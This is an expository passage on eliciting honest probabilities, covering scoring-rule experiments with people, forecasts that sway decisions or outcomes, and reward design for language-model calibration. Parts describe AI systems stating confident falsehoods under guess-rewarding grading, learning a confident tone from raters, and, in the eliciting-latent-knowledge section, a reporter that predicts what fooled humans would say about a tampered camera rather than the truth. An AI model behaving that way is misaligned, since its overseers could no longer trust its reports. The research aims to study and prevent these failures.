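The proof assumes that respondents care only about expected pay, but most people would give up a little of it for more safety. With a belief of 0.8, an honest report earns 0.96 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. A report of 0.74 earns 0.93 or 0.45, which is less on average but also less risky. If the respondent's satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, they will maximise

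$$0.8\sqrt{1-(1-q)^2} + 0.2\sqrt{1-q^2}$$

and the maximum is at *q* ≈ 0.74. The same person would turn a belief of 0.90 into a report of 0.83, and would report a belief of 0.50 correctly. Risk aversion therefore pulls reports towards 50%.

Respondents may also have other money at stake in the event. Suppose the same cautious person thinks their football team has a 50% chance of winning and already holds a bet that pays 1 if it does. They will be poorer if the team loses, so they want the scoring rule to pay more in that case, and their best report is about 41%. This is hedging, and it can happen in any experiment that pays people both for playing a game and for forecasting its outcome. Experimenters usually try to prevent it by paying for only one task, chosen at random.

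Even someone with no reason to misreport has little financial reason to be careful. The expected loss from a wrong report is (*q* − *p*)², so an error of 10 percentage points costs 1% of the stake, or 8 cents if the stake is $8. At that stake, a graduate in the extinction survey who believed 1 in 15 million and reported 5% would have had an expected loss of 2 cents, even if payment after extinction were possible. A slight preference for round numbers could easily outweigh a loss that small.

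### Paying in chances of winning

The binarized scoring rule is an attempt to solve the risk problem. It keeps the quadratic formula but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. If the prize is $8, the respondent has a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of winning it if the event happens, and a 1 − *q*² chance if it doesn't. Now there are only two possible results, $8 or nothing, and if *u* measures how much the respondent values money, their expected utility is

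$$u(0) + \Pr(\text{win})\,[u(8) - u(0)]$$

However cautious they are, the best they can do is maximise the chance of winning, which means reporting *q* = *p*.

The elicitor can apply the rule without showing respondents a formula, by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the respondent wins unless both numbers are above *q*, the probability they reported. If it doesn't happen, they win unless both are below *q*. Their chance of losing is therefore (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't.

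Cedric Smith proposed in 1961 that people be paid in lottery tickets, and Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui named the binarized rule in 2013. They found that it produced more accurate reports than the quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed this with 120 people who saw exactly how many of an urn's 100 balls were red. When the right answer wasn't 50%, risk-averse participants missed it by an average of 15 points under the quadratic rule and 9 under the binarized one. Risk-neutral participants were about equally accurate under both rules, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that people who enjoy risk will be less accurate under the quadratic rule, but the 17 such participants were equally accurate under both.

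The binarized rule removed less than half of the pull toward 50%, though. Honest reports for these urns would have averaged 32.5 points away from 50%. The risk-averse participants' reports averaged 19 points away under the quadratic rule and 25 under the binarized one.

### What people do when they see the incentives

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether the binarized rule makes people report honestly. A computer picked a red urn or a blue urn. The experimenters showed participants the chance that it had picked the red one, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report that chance while it was still on the screen. Participants did this ten times, with chances of 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%, and could win $8. Each version of the experiment had about 60 participants, who all learned that accurate reports gave them the best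 chance of winning.

In the version with full information, the screen also showed the chances of winning that went with every possible report. For a participant who knows that the red urn has an 80% chance, the options look like this (the experimenters showed the two middle columns, but not the last one):

| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
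| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

With this information, 41.5% of the reports were false, and only 15% of participants were truthful all ten times. The average false report was off by 17 points, so these were not misclicks. Without the numbers, 21.7% of the reports were false, and half of the participants were truthful all ten times.

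Other groups got a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, a verbal description of the two random draws, or gradual feedback. The feedback group started without numbers, but after each round they saw what chance of winning their reports had earned. The last three columns cover only the questions where the right answer wasn't 50%:

| Information about the incentives | False, all questions | False | Too close to 50% | Too close to the nearer end |
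|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full numbers | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Full numbers and calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 34.1% | 40.5% | 8.7% | 27.5% |

(The remaining false reports were on the wrong side of 50%.)

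The incentive table may explain why people with full information gave reports closer to 50%. Moving from 80% to 70% raises the chance of winning by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if it is red. That seems worthwhile if you forget that red is four times as likely. A report of 50% guarantees a 75% chance of winning, and several participants said afterwards that they had chosen it for this reason. The calculator helped because it weighted the two chances for them. Comparing the groups, Danz and colleagues attribute roughly 38% of the false reports to the task itself, 25% to difficulty combining the two chances, and 37% to something else about the incentives, such as a wish to hedge. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported.

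The feedback group fits this account less well. False reports became much more common in this group as people learned about the incentives, and the paper counts this as growing bias towards the centre. But in the last two rounds, three times as many reports were too extreme as were too close to 50%. This may be because participants saw only the chance they had earned for the urn that came up. That was usually the likelier urn, for which a more extreme report would have earned them a higher chance. The feedback result supports the claim that information about the incentives causes errors, but not that these errors always lean towards 50%.

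As a further check, 162 other people chose between pairs of lottery tickets with the chances shown above, without any mention of beliefs. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, half chose a pair whose chances were more equal than those of the best pair.

The quadratic rule did no better. With numbers, 39.2% of reports were false, compared with 25.6% without them. Risk attitudes again did not predict the errors, contrary to what Erkal and colleagues found for the same rule. It is therefore unclear how much of the pull towards 50% came from risk aversion, the problem the binarized rule was designed to solve.

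### A reversed conclusion about confidence

This kind of distortion can change what a study finds. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund reported that men were more willing than equally able women to enter a competition, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online. Students added numbers for a fixed rate per answer or in a tournament of four, chose which scheme they preferred, and then gave the probability that they had come first, second, third or fourth. The binarized rule determined their pay for these probabilities, but only half of the students saw the numbers it used.

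Among students who didn't see the numbers, women gave themselves a 15-point lower chance of coming first than men with similar scores. Controlling for confidence reduced the gender gap in entering the tournament from 26 to 15 points. Among those who saw the numbers, the gap in confidence was only 4 points and not statistically significant, and controlling for it did not reduce the gap in entry (36 points before, 38 after). A researcher with only the second dataset would conclude that differences in confidence don't contribute to the gap in entry.

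This evidence is weaker than that from the urn experiment because the two groups had only 74 and 68 students. The confidence gaps of 15 and 4 points differ by 11, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could explain the difference. But the difference is in the direction expected from the urn results.

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but the reanalysis did not test whether new participants would behave in the same way.

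Experimenters could withhold the payoff numbers from participants, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this because incentives that work only when nobody understands them aren't really serving their purpose. They suggest asking for less information and using a simpler payment rule. For example, an experimenter could ask which outcome is most likely and pay only if it happens, as Niederle and Vesterlund did in 2007 when they asked students to guess their ranks.

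Their urn test also suits language models. Yamin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which a prompt about a squared-error score changed Llama 4 Scout's probabilities. But they used medical cases, where the model's belief isn't known in advance as it is with the urns, so the experiment can't show whether Llama's answers became more or less honest.

### Paid answers compared with unpaid ones

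An elicitor who doesn't want to explain any of this can pay everyone a flat fee. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared a flat fee with two incentive schemes among 470 online workers. One was the binarized rule. The other draws a random number *W* from 0 to 100. If the reported percentage is at least *W*, the respondent wins a bonus if the statement is true. If the reported percentage is below *W*, they have a *W*% chance of winning the bonus. An honest report always gives the respondent whichever of these two bets they think is better.

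On questions with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, 59.5% of answers were exactly right with the flat fee, 61.6% with the binarized rule and 53.6% with the random-number scheme. These differences were not statistically significant. The incentives seemed to help people without a college degree, but skill with numbers mattered far more than payment. Both incentive schemes took about three minutes longer than the flat fee, in a study that lasted around 14 minutes.

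The binarized rule made a clearer difference on questions where people had to form an opinion, such as whether more Americans work in coal than in solar power. Answers of exactly 50% were 8.5 percentage points less common than with the flat fee, and more answers fell on the correct side of 50%.

This is compatible with the urn experiment, where the binarized rule seemed to push people towards 50%, because Burdea and Woon knew of that result and deliberately said little about the numbers behind the payments. Answers of 50% can also have different causes. Some people write 50 because they haven't thought about the question, as in the studies of "fifty-fifty" answers, and paying for accuracy can reduce these answers by getting people to think. Others know the answer but choose 50 because it guarantees a 75% chance of the prize, and giving people details about the incentives can make this more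 common.

Payment also fails to remove partition dependence. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) used the binarized rule without showing the numbers, and varied the number of categories in the question. People asked for their chances of coming first and not coming first in a group of four gave first place 38% on average. People asked for a probability for each of the four ranks gave it 22%. The average chance of coming first must be 25%, so a researcher would find overconfidence with the first question but not the second. The number of categories also affected answers in an urn experiment, among sports bettors, and in a German central bank survey about inflation.

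Zihlmann explains this with the formula from the section on partitions, in which a report is a mixture of the belief and an equal split over the categories. In the urn experiment, the estimated weight on the equal split was 0.26. The same method gives (0.38 − 0.22)/(1/2 − 1/4) = 0.64 when applied to the averages for first place. The weight evidently varies a lot between tasks, which matters for correcting paid reports statistically.

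With two categories, the equal split is also the middle of the scale, so a pull towards one looks the same as a pull towards the other. The equal split can't fully explain what Danz and colleagues found, because their participants showed no pull towards 50% when the numbers were hidden. Those participants only had to repeat a probability they had just read, while Zihlmann's had to work one out from the colour of a ball. People may lean on the equal split mainly when they are unsure of the answer. In the urn experiment, participants who said they were less certain gave more compressed reports.

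### When the forecast affects the decision

So far we have assumed that the forecast doesn't affect what happens next. But people often ask for probabilities because they have a decision to make, and a scoring rule that is proper when nobody acts on the forecast may then reward bad advice.

Suppose a company will run whichever of two advertising campaigns an expert rates as more likely to succeed. The expert believes that campaign A has a 60% chance and campaign B a 10% chance. If the expert reports honestly, the company runs A, and the quadratic rule pays an expected 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. If the expert instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the company runs B, and the expected payment is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The expert earns more because an almost certain failure is easier to predict than a likely success.

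In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm found a payment rule that solves most of this problem. In this example, it amounts to deducting 1 from the expert's payment whenever the chosen campaign fails. If the chosen campaign has a true chance *p* and the expert reported *q*, the expected payment becomes *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². This is highest when the company runs the better campaign and the expert reports its chance honestly. But the rule doesn't reward honesty about the other campaign. Reports of 60% for A and 50% for B earn exactly as much as reports of 60% and 10%, because the company never finds out how B would have done.

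*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) proved that a payment can make full honesty the expert's only best policy if every option always has some chance of being chosen. One way is to divide the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the company runs B only once in 100 cases, it must pay 100 times as much for an accurate forecast about B, and it must actually run B in that one case. Chen, Kash and Ruberry propose asking the expert to recommend an action instead, which avoids the random choice but doesn't give the company the expert's probabilities.

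Markets make the problem harder. In a decision market, traders bet on how each option would turn out, and the organiser picks the option with the best price and cancels the bets on the rest. Othman and Sandholm imagine a trader who believes two options have chances of 80% and 75%, while the market prices are 80% and 30%. Correcting the second price to 75% earns nothing, because the organiser still picks the first option. Raising it to 81% makes the organiser pick the second option, which is worse, and gives the trader an expected profit of (0.75 − 0.30)² − (0.81 − 0.75)² ≈ 0.20 under their quadratic payment rule. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* gives a similar example about hiring, in which a manipulator can push down the price of the better candidate without losing money, because the bets on that candidate are cancelled.

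The experts discussed so far care only about their pay for the forecast. An expert who also stands to gain from the decision has a more obvious motive to mislead, and a few dollars for accuracy won't outweigh a contract worth thousands. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that take account of the expert's interest in the decision.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

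A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. If a newspaper predicts a run on a bank, some readers will withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study this problem for human experts and for AI systems that only make predictions. If *w*(*q*) is the chance of the event once the forecaster has announced *q*, an honest forecast is one that remains correct after people have heard it, so that *w*(*q*) = *q*. Such a value is called a fixed point.

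Proper scoring rules generally don't reward fixed points. Suppose that raising the forecast by one point raises the chance of the event by α points, where α is less than 1/2. Under the quadratic rule, the best forecast (unless it lies at 0 or 1) satisfies

$$q - w(q) = \alpha\,(q - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

so the error is the forecaster's influence times the distance of the forecast from 50%. If α is 0.25 and the honest forecast is 70%, the forecaster does best by announcing 80%, which raises the true chance to only 72.5%. The forecaster accepts some inaccuracy in order to make the event more predictable. This distortion pushes reports away from 50%, in the opposite direction from risk aversion.

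Oesterheld and colleagues give a formula for the bank in which there are three honest forecasts:

$$w(q) = q - \tfrac{3}{2}(q - 0.1)(q - 0.6)(q - 0.9)$$

If a forecaster announced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run, the true chance would equal the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the forecaster would expect a payment of 0.91 from announcing 10%. But announcing that a run is certain would make its true chance 94.6%, for an expected payment of 0.946. The forecast that pays the most is therefore false, and it would very probably destroy the bank.

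Changing the scoring rule helps only to a limited extent. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some rules bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Bringing it closer requires penalties for the same error to vary more across the probability scale. An expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near 67% and a few cents for the same error near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also finds that proper rules can reward manipulation, and considers letting users audit experts and penalise those who fail.

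Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. This is easier with an AI system, because its developers can choose how to use scores in training. They can take the outcomes that followed the last forecast as given, adjust the forecast to fit them, publish the new forecast and repeat. If this process settles, it settles at a fixed point, so the final forecast is honest. But the process isn't designed to find the fixed point that is best for anyone. In the bank example, a system that starts just below 60% ends up correctly forecasting a 10% chance of a run, and one that starts just above 60% ends up correctly forecasting 90%.

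## Training language models to report probabilities

Payment influences people because they want money. The elicitor announces a rule, and the respondent decides how to react to it. Reinforcement learning changes a language model directly, without relying on such a decision. A program scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. A better score can therefore come from a change in the belief *b*, in the report, or in how closely the report follows the belief.

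### One training step

Suppose a model has to choose between answers A and B on a type of question where A is right 60% of the time. It gives A a token probability of 0.6, so it is perfectly calibrated. The training program samples one answer, scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and makes the sampled answer more likely in proportion to its score. With the standard method, a rewarded A raises the log-odds of A by 0.4η, and a rewarded B lowers them by 0.6η, where η is the step size. The program samples a correct A in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases and a correct B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The average change in the log-odds is therefore

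$$\eta\,(0.36 \times 0.4 - 0.16 \times 0.6) = 0.048\,\eta$$

Training pushes up the probability of A even though that probability was already right. If *p* is the probability of A, the expected score is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which rises until *p* = 1. The first payment rule in the previous section had the same problem, because it rewarded people for claiming certainty. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can leave a model with most of its probability on a single output.

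A small change to the score removes the push. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward of *c* − *p*, where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer it chose. A correct A now earns 0.4 and a wrong A loses 0.6, which averages 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The average for B is also zero, so the model stays at 60%. In general, if ∇ stands for the direction of change in the parameters, the average step is

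$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a - p_a)\,\nabla \log p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla \sum_a (c_a - p_a)^2$$

The sum on the right is the Brier score, the quadratic rule written as a penalty, so this reward trains the model on a proper scoring rule. The reward is useful when the program only learns whether the chosen answer was right. For example, an office that forwards a letter to the wrong department finds out that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right.

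Neither version of the step measures a belief. The program adjusts whichever parameters affected the output, and several kinds of change can raise the score. The model may learn more about the subject, or it may learn to express the same uncertainty with a different number. It may also learn that 60% scores well on this type of question and write it regardless of the individual case.

### Grading that rewards guessing

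Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever *p* is above zero. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday at random is right about once in 365 tries, which still gives a higher average score than saying "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

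A penalty of *L* points for errors changes the calculation. A guess now earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

The break-even probability is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with minor fabrications. The grading matters even when developers don't train on these tests, because they also use the results to choose between versions of a model. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than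 that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating the grading rule in the question, and tested this with four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. With a penalty of 3, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right, and the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right.

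Developers can also give models credit for abstaining during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. But an "I don't know" shows only that the model's confidence is below some threshold.

### Ratings that reward a confident tone

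Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers use the predicted ratings as rewards to train the first model. If the raters can't check every answer, this training can favour confident answers over accurate ones.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and raters notice half of its errors. They give a confident answer 8 points if they notice no error and 2 if they notice one. They give a cautious answer 7 points if they notice no error and 4 if they notice one. Confident answers then average 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points, and cautious answers average 6.4. If the raters noticed every error, cautious answers would score higher, with an average of 5.8 points against 5.6. These numbers are invented, but they show that raters can penalize confident errors more than cautious ones and still train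 a model to sound too sure.

The best-known evidence comes from calibration charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. They covered multiple-choice questions and used the model's token probability for each option as its confidence. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and clearly worse afterwards. Kalai and colleagues explain why it was well calibrated at first. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next token of existing text and is penalized by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, so the first stage, unlike the later ones, rewards honest token probabilities.

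The finding did not fully extend to written percentages. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 work in which models trained on human ratings were better calibrated in their written confidence than in their token probabilities.

Newer models are still often overconfident, as the SimpleQA scores show, but it is hard to know how much of this comes from human ratings. Developers now also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is usually 1 or 0, and this can cause overconfidence even without human raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states flatly that preference training rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. The raters' incentives make this plausible, but measuring the effect in a current model would require training two copies that differ only in the preference stage.

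### Rewards built from scoring rules

The obvious remedy is to have the model write a confidence *q* next to its answer and to score both. Damani and colleagues use the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For any given answer, the squared term makes the honest confidence the best one, *q* = *p*. The expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

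This reward is closely related to credit for abstaining. Suppose "I don't know" earns *t* points, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The program draws *t* at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever *q* is above *t*. Its average score is

$$qc + \int_q^1 t\,dt = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + c - (q - c)^2\right]$$

which is the same reward apart from a constant and a factor of one half. Asking for a probability and scoring it this way therefore amounts to asking "would you answer?" at every possible threshold. (It is also the random-number scheme that Burdea and Woon used to pay online workers.)

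The reward needs both the point for correctness and the squared penalty. With the penalty alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reported honestly, would lose 0.24 on average. The logarithmic rule has this problem even with the point for correctness. The same 60% answer then earns an average of 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under this rule, the model scores higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues raise this objection to two earlier methods that trained only for calibration, including *Rewarding Doubt* by Stangel and colleagues, which used a logarithmic score with a cap on the penalty.

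*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards reduced accuracy mainly on harder questions, much as the calculation predicts. Even among rewards designed to avoid this problem, some left models relatively overconfident and others relatively underconfident.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions, from trivia to mathematics. To compute the calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both the calibration error and the Brier score:

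| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Other tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

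A model that is right 63% of the time and always claims 100% confidence has a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.37. The model trained only for correctness had these scores on HotpotQA, so it must have claimed near-certainty almost every time. Its calibration error there fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because more of its answers were right. On the other tasks, its accuracy barely changed and its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which suggests that training had changed its reports more than its knowledge.

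Adding the calibration term cut the calibration error to 0.03 on HotpotQA while reducing accuracy very little. A model that always wrote 62% would also be well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 could have come from learning a single number. The model did learn somewhat more than that. When the researchers compared right answers with wrong ones, the right answer had the higher confidence about 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the other tasks, its Brier score of 0.21 is far better than the 0.46 from ordinary training, but only slightly better than the 0.25 it would get by always writing 50%.

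The model also wrote an average of 249 tokens per HotpotQA answer instead of 92, because it analysed its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write such an analysis barely reduced its calibration error (0.34), so the reward affected calibration much more than the prompt did.

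When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the calibration reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right, did equally well and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A version that was first trained on 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis had the lowest calibration error, but its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the reward to include the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

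Training for calibration doesn't guarantee coherent probabilities. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Since at most one answer could be right, the total should not exceed 1. The total was close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks. *Narrow Decision Models* reports that Jev, the commercial model whose probabilities for three labels summed to 1.14, was also trained with what its developer calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions.

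### Naming a scoring rule in the prompt

A much cheaper method is to tell a finished model that a proper scoring rule will determine its score. Nothing then adjusts the parameters, and the model receives no payment. Yamin and colleagues did this by adding a notice about squared error to their medical questions and, as the first section described, only Llama 4 Scout's answers clearly moved. The averages over four datasets show the size of the gap between answers with and without the notice, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise alone would produce a gap of about 1.4 times the spread:

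| | Spread among repeats | Gap expected from noise | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.156 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.136 | 0.218 |

If Llama's answers were equally noisy with both prompts, the notice moved them by about √(0.218² − 0.136²) = 0.17, or 17 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for heart disease and 25 for diabetes. The comparison with noise is only rough, because both GPT-5 gaps are smaller than the spread, which would be impossible if the answers were independent and had the same spread throughout.

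The lack of effect in the other models is hard to interpret, because a model that already reports honestly and a model that ignores the notice would both have no reason to change their answers when a proper rule is announced. A rule that rewards dishonesty would distinguish them. For example, a penalty equal to the absolute error rewards exaggeration, like the first payment rule in the previous section. A respondent who wants the best score under it should report 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it. Yamin and colleagues wrote a prompt with this penalty, but their table of shifts covers only squared error. The notice also asked for the model's "best probability estimate", and that phrase alone could have moved Llama's answers. An experimenter could check this by keeping the phrase and leaving out the rule.

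### Eliciting latent knowledge

All the rewards so far depend on someone knowing the right answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask what happens when an AI system knows something that its human evaluators can't see. They imagine a model that predicts what security cameras will show after a series of actions. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions may work by tampering with the cameras.

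Suppose the cameras monitor a diamond, and one plan lets a thief take it and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens. To predict correctly what the cameras will show, the model has to represent the photograph in some way. Its developers therefore train a reporter, an additional component that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people have checked.

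A reporter could do well in this training either by translating what the model knows into an answer or by working out what a human would conclude from the pictures. Both methods give the same answers wherever the human is right, so the score can't determine which one the reporter learns. If someone tampers with the camera to hide a theft, only the first method reveals the theft.

Adding cases that fool the evaluators makes things worse if the evaluators also supply the labels. Let *h* be the probability that a human will say the diamond is there. The expected quadratic penalty for a report *q* is

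$$h(1 - h) + (q - h)^2$$

which is smallest at *q* = *h*, whatever the model believes. If the model gives the diamond a 1% chance of being there and the human is 99% likely to say that it is, an honest report of 1% has an expected penalty of 0.97. A report of 99% has one of 0.01. The rule is still proper, but for a forecast of the human's verdict instead of a report about the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center, which published their work, evaluates possible solutions through a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable situation in which it fails. The situation doesn't have to be likely, so a method that fails in this game might still work in practice.

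One group of proposals improves the labels. Developers could hire experts, install more sensors or have AI assistants explain what is going on. They could also stage thefts, so that they know the right answer even when the pictures look fine. But a reporter can also learn to predict what these better-informed people would conclude, and it will still fail wherever the model has information they lack.

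The model may also lack the concept of a diamond and represent the world in concepts that people don't have. An honest reporter would then have to identify which of the model's internal states count as "the diamond is there", and human labels may not be enough to decide the unusual cases. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology identification and consider it a crucial part of the larger problem.

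Other proposals penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that reading off a known fact is simpler than simulating a person. This fails if the model's own concepts are hard to translate into human terms and it already contains a good simulation of people, which it may need for its predictions. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, since roughly guessing what a human would say may be quicker than translating faithfully.

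Developers could also require the reporter's answers to be consistent with each other. This would catch a reporter whose answers place the diamond both in the vault and with a thief. But a person fooled by the photograph would consistently say that the diamond is there, that nobody has taken it and that the camera works, so a reporter that imitates this person would pass.

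## How the person asking influences the answer

A model trained to match its evaluators' conclusions has learned to base its answers on who is asking rather than on the question. People do something similar, usually to a lesser degree, when they fill in questionnaires. They may work out what the person asking knows, which answer that person hopes for, or which answer would make themselves look good. Using what the person asking knows can be sensible, but answering to please or impress makes the answer a less reliable guide to what the respondent believes.

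### What a question implies

In 1973, Kahneman and Tversky told people that psychologists had interviewed a group of engineers and lawyers and written short descriptions of them. One description was of a careful, ambitious man who had no interest in politics and enjoyed carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. People thought he was probably an engineer, whether engineers made up 30% of the group or 70%. The experiment became a standard example of people ignoring base rates.

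Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1987), in *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, offered another explanation. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, listeners assume that speakers are trying to be truthful, informative and relevant. A psychologist who mentions mathematical puzzles when describing a man presumably thinks they are relevant. The researchers gave a similar description to 44 German students and told them that 30% of the group were engineers. Students who thought a psychologist had written the description gave the man a 76% chance of being an engineer. Those who thought a computer had picked the sentences at random from psychologists' files put the chance at 40%.

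In odds, the base rate of 30% is 0.43 and the answer of 76% is 3.17, so the psychologist's description multiplied the odds by about 7.4. The same sentences from the computer multiplied them by only 1.6. Giving the details more weight would be reasonable if a psychologist really had chosen them because they were revealing. The students' mistake was to trust an experimenter who had deliberately supplied details of little value.

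This evidence is weak because each condition had only 11 students. The pattern also reversed when the instructions presented the task as one for statisticians. The students then gave 55% if a researcher had written the description and 74% if the computer had picked the sentences. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that people see random sampling as a sign of quality in a statistical setting. They had considered this possibility beforehand, but had also thought that people might see the description as irrelevant to a statistical task, whoever had written it.

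People can also take cues from the order and variety of questions. In a second experiment, 48 American students estimated how likely the engineer-like man was to be an engineer. Those who had just judged someone else from the same group said 73% on average, and those who judged only him said 62%. Students who judged him twice, as a member of two groups with different shares of engineers, said 51% when the group was 30% engineers. The students apparently assumed that whatever varied between the questions was what the experimenter cared about.

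Answer options also give people information. In *Response alternatives*, Schwarz and Hippler (1990) describe an experiment in which people reported how much television they watched each day. On one scale, the highest option was "more than 2½ hours", and 16.2% of people chose it. On the other, the lowest option was "up to 2½ hours", and 37.5% chose something higher. Most people can't remember all their viewing, so they estimate, and they assume that the middle of the scale is typical. The scale therefore changes the belief itself, at least while they are answering.

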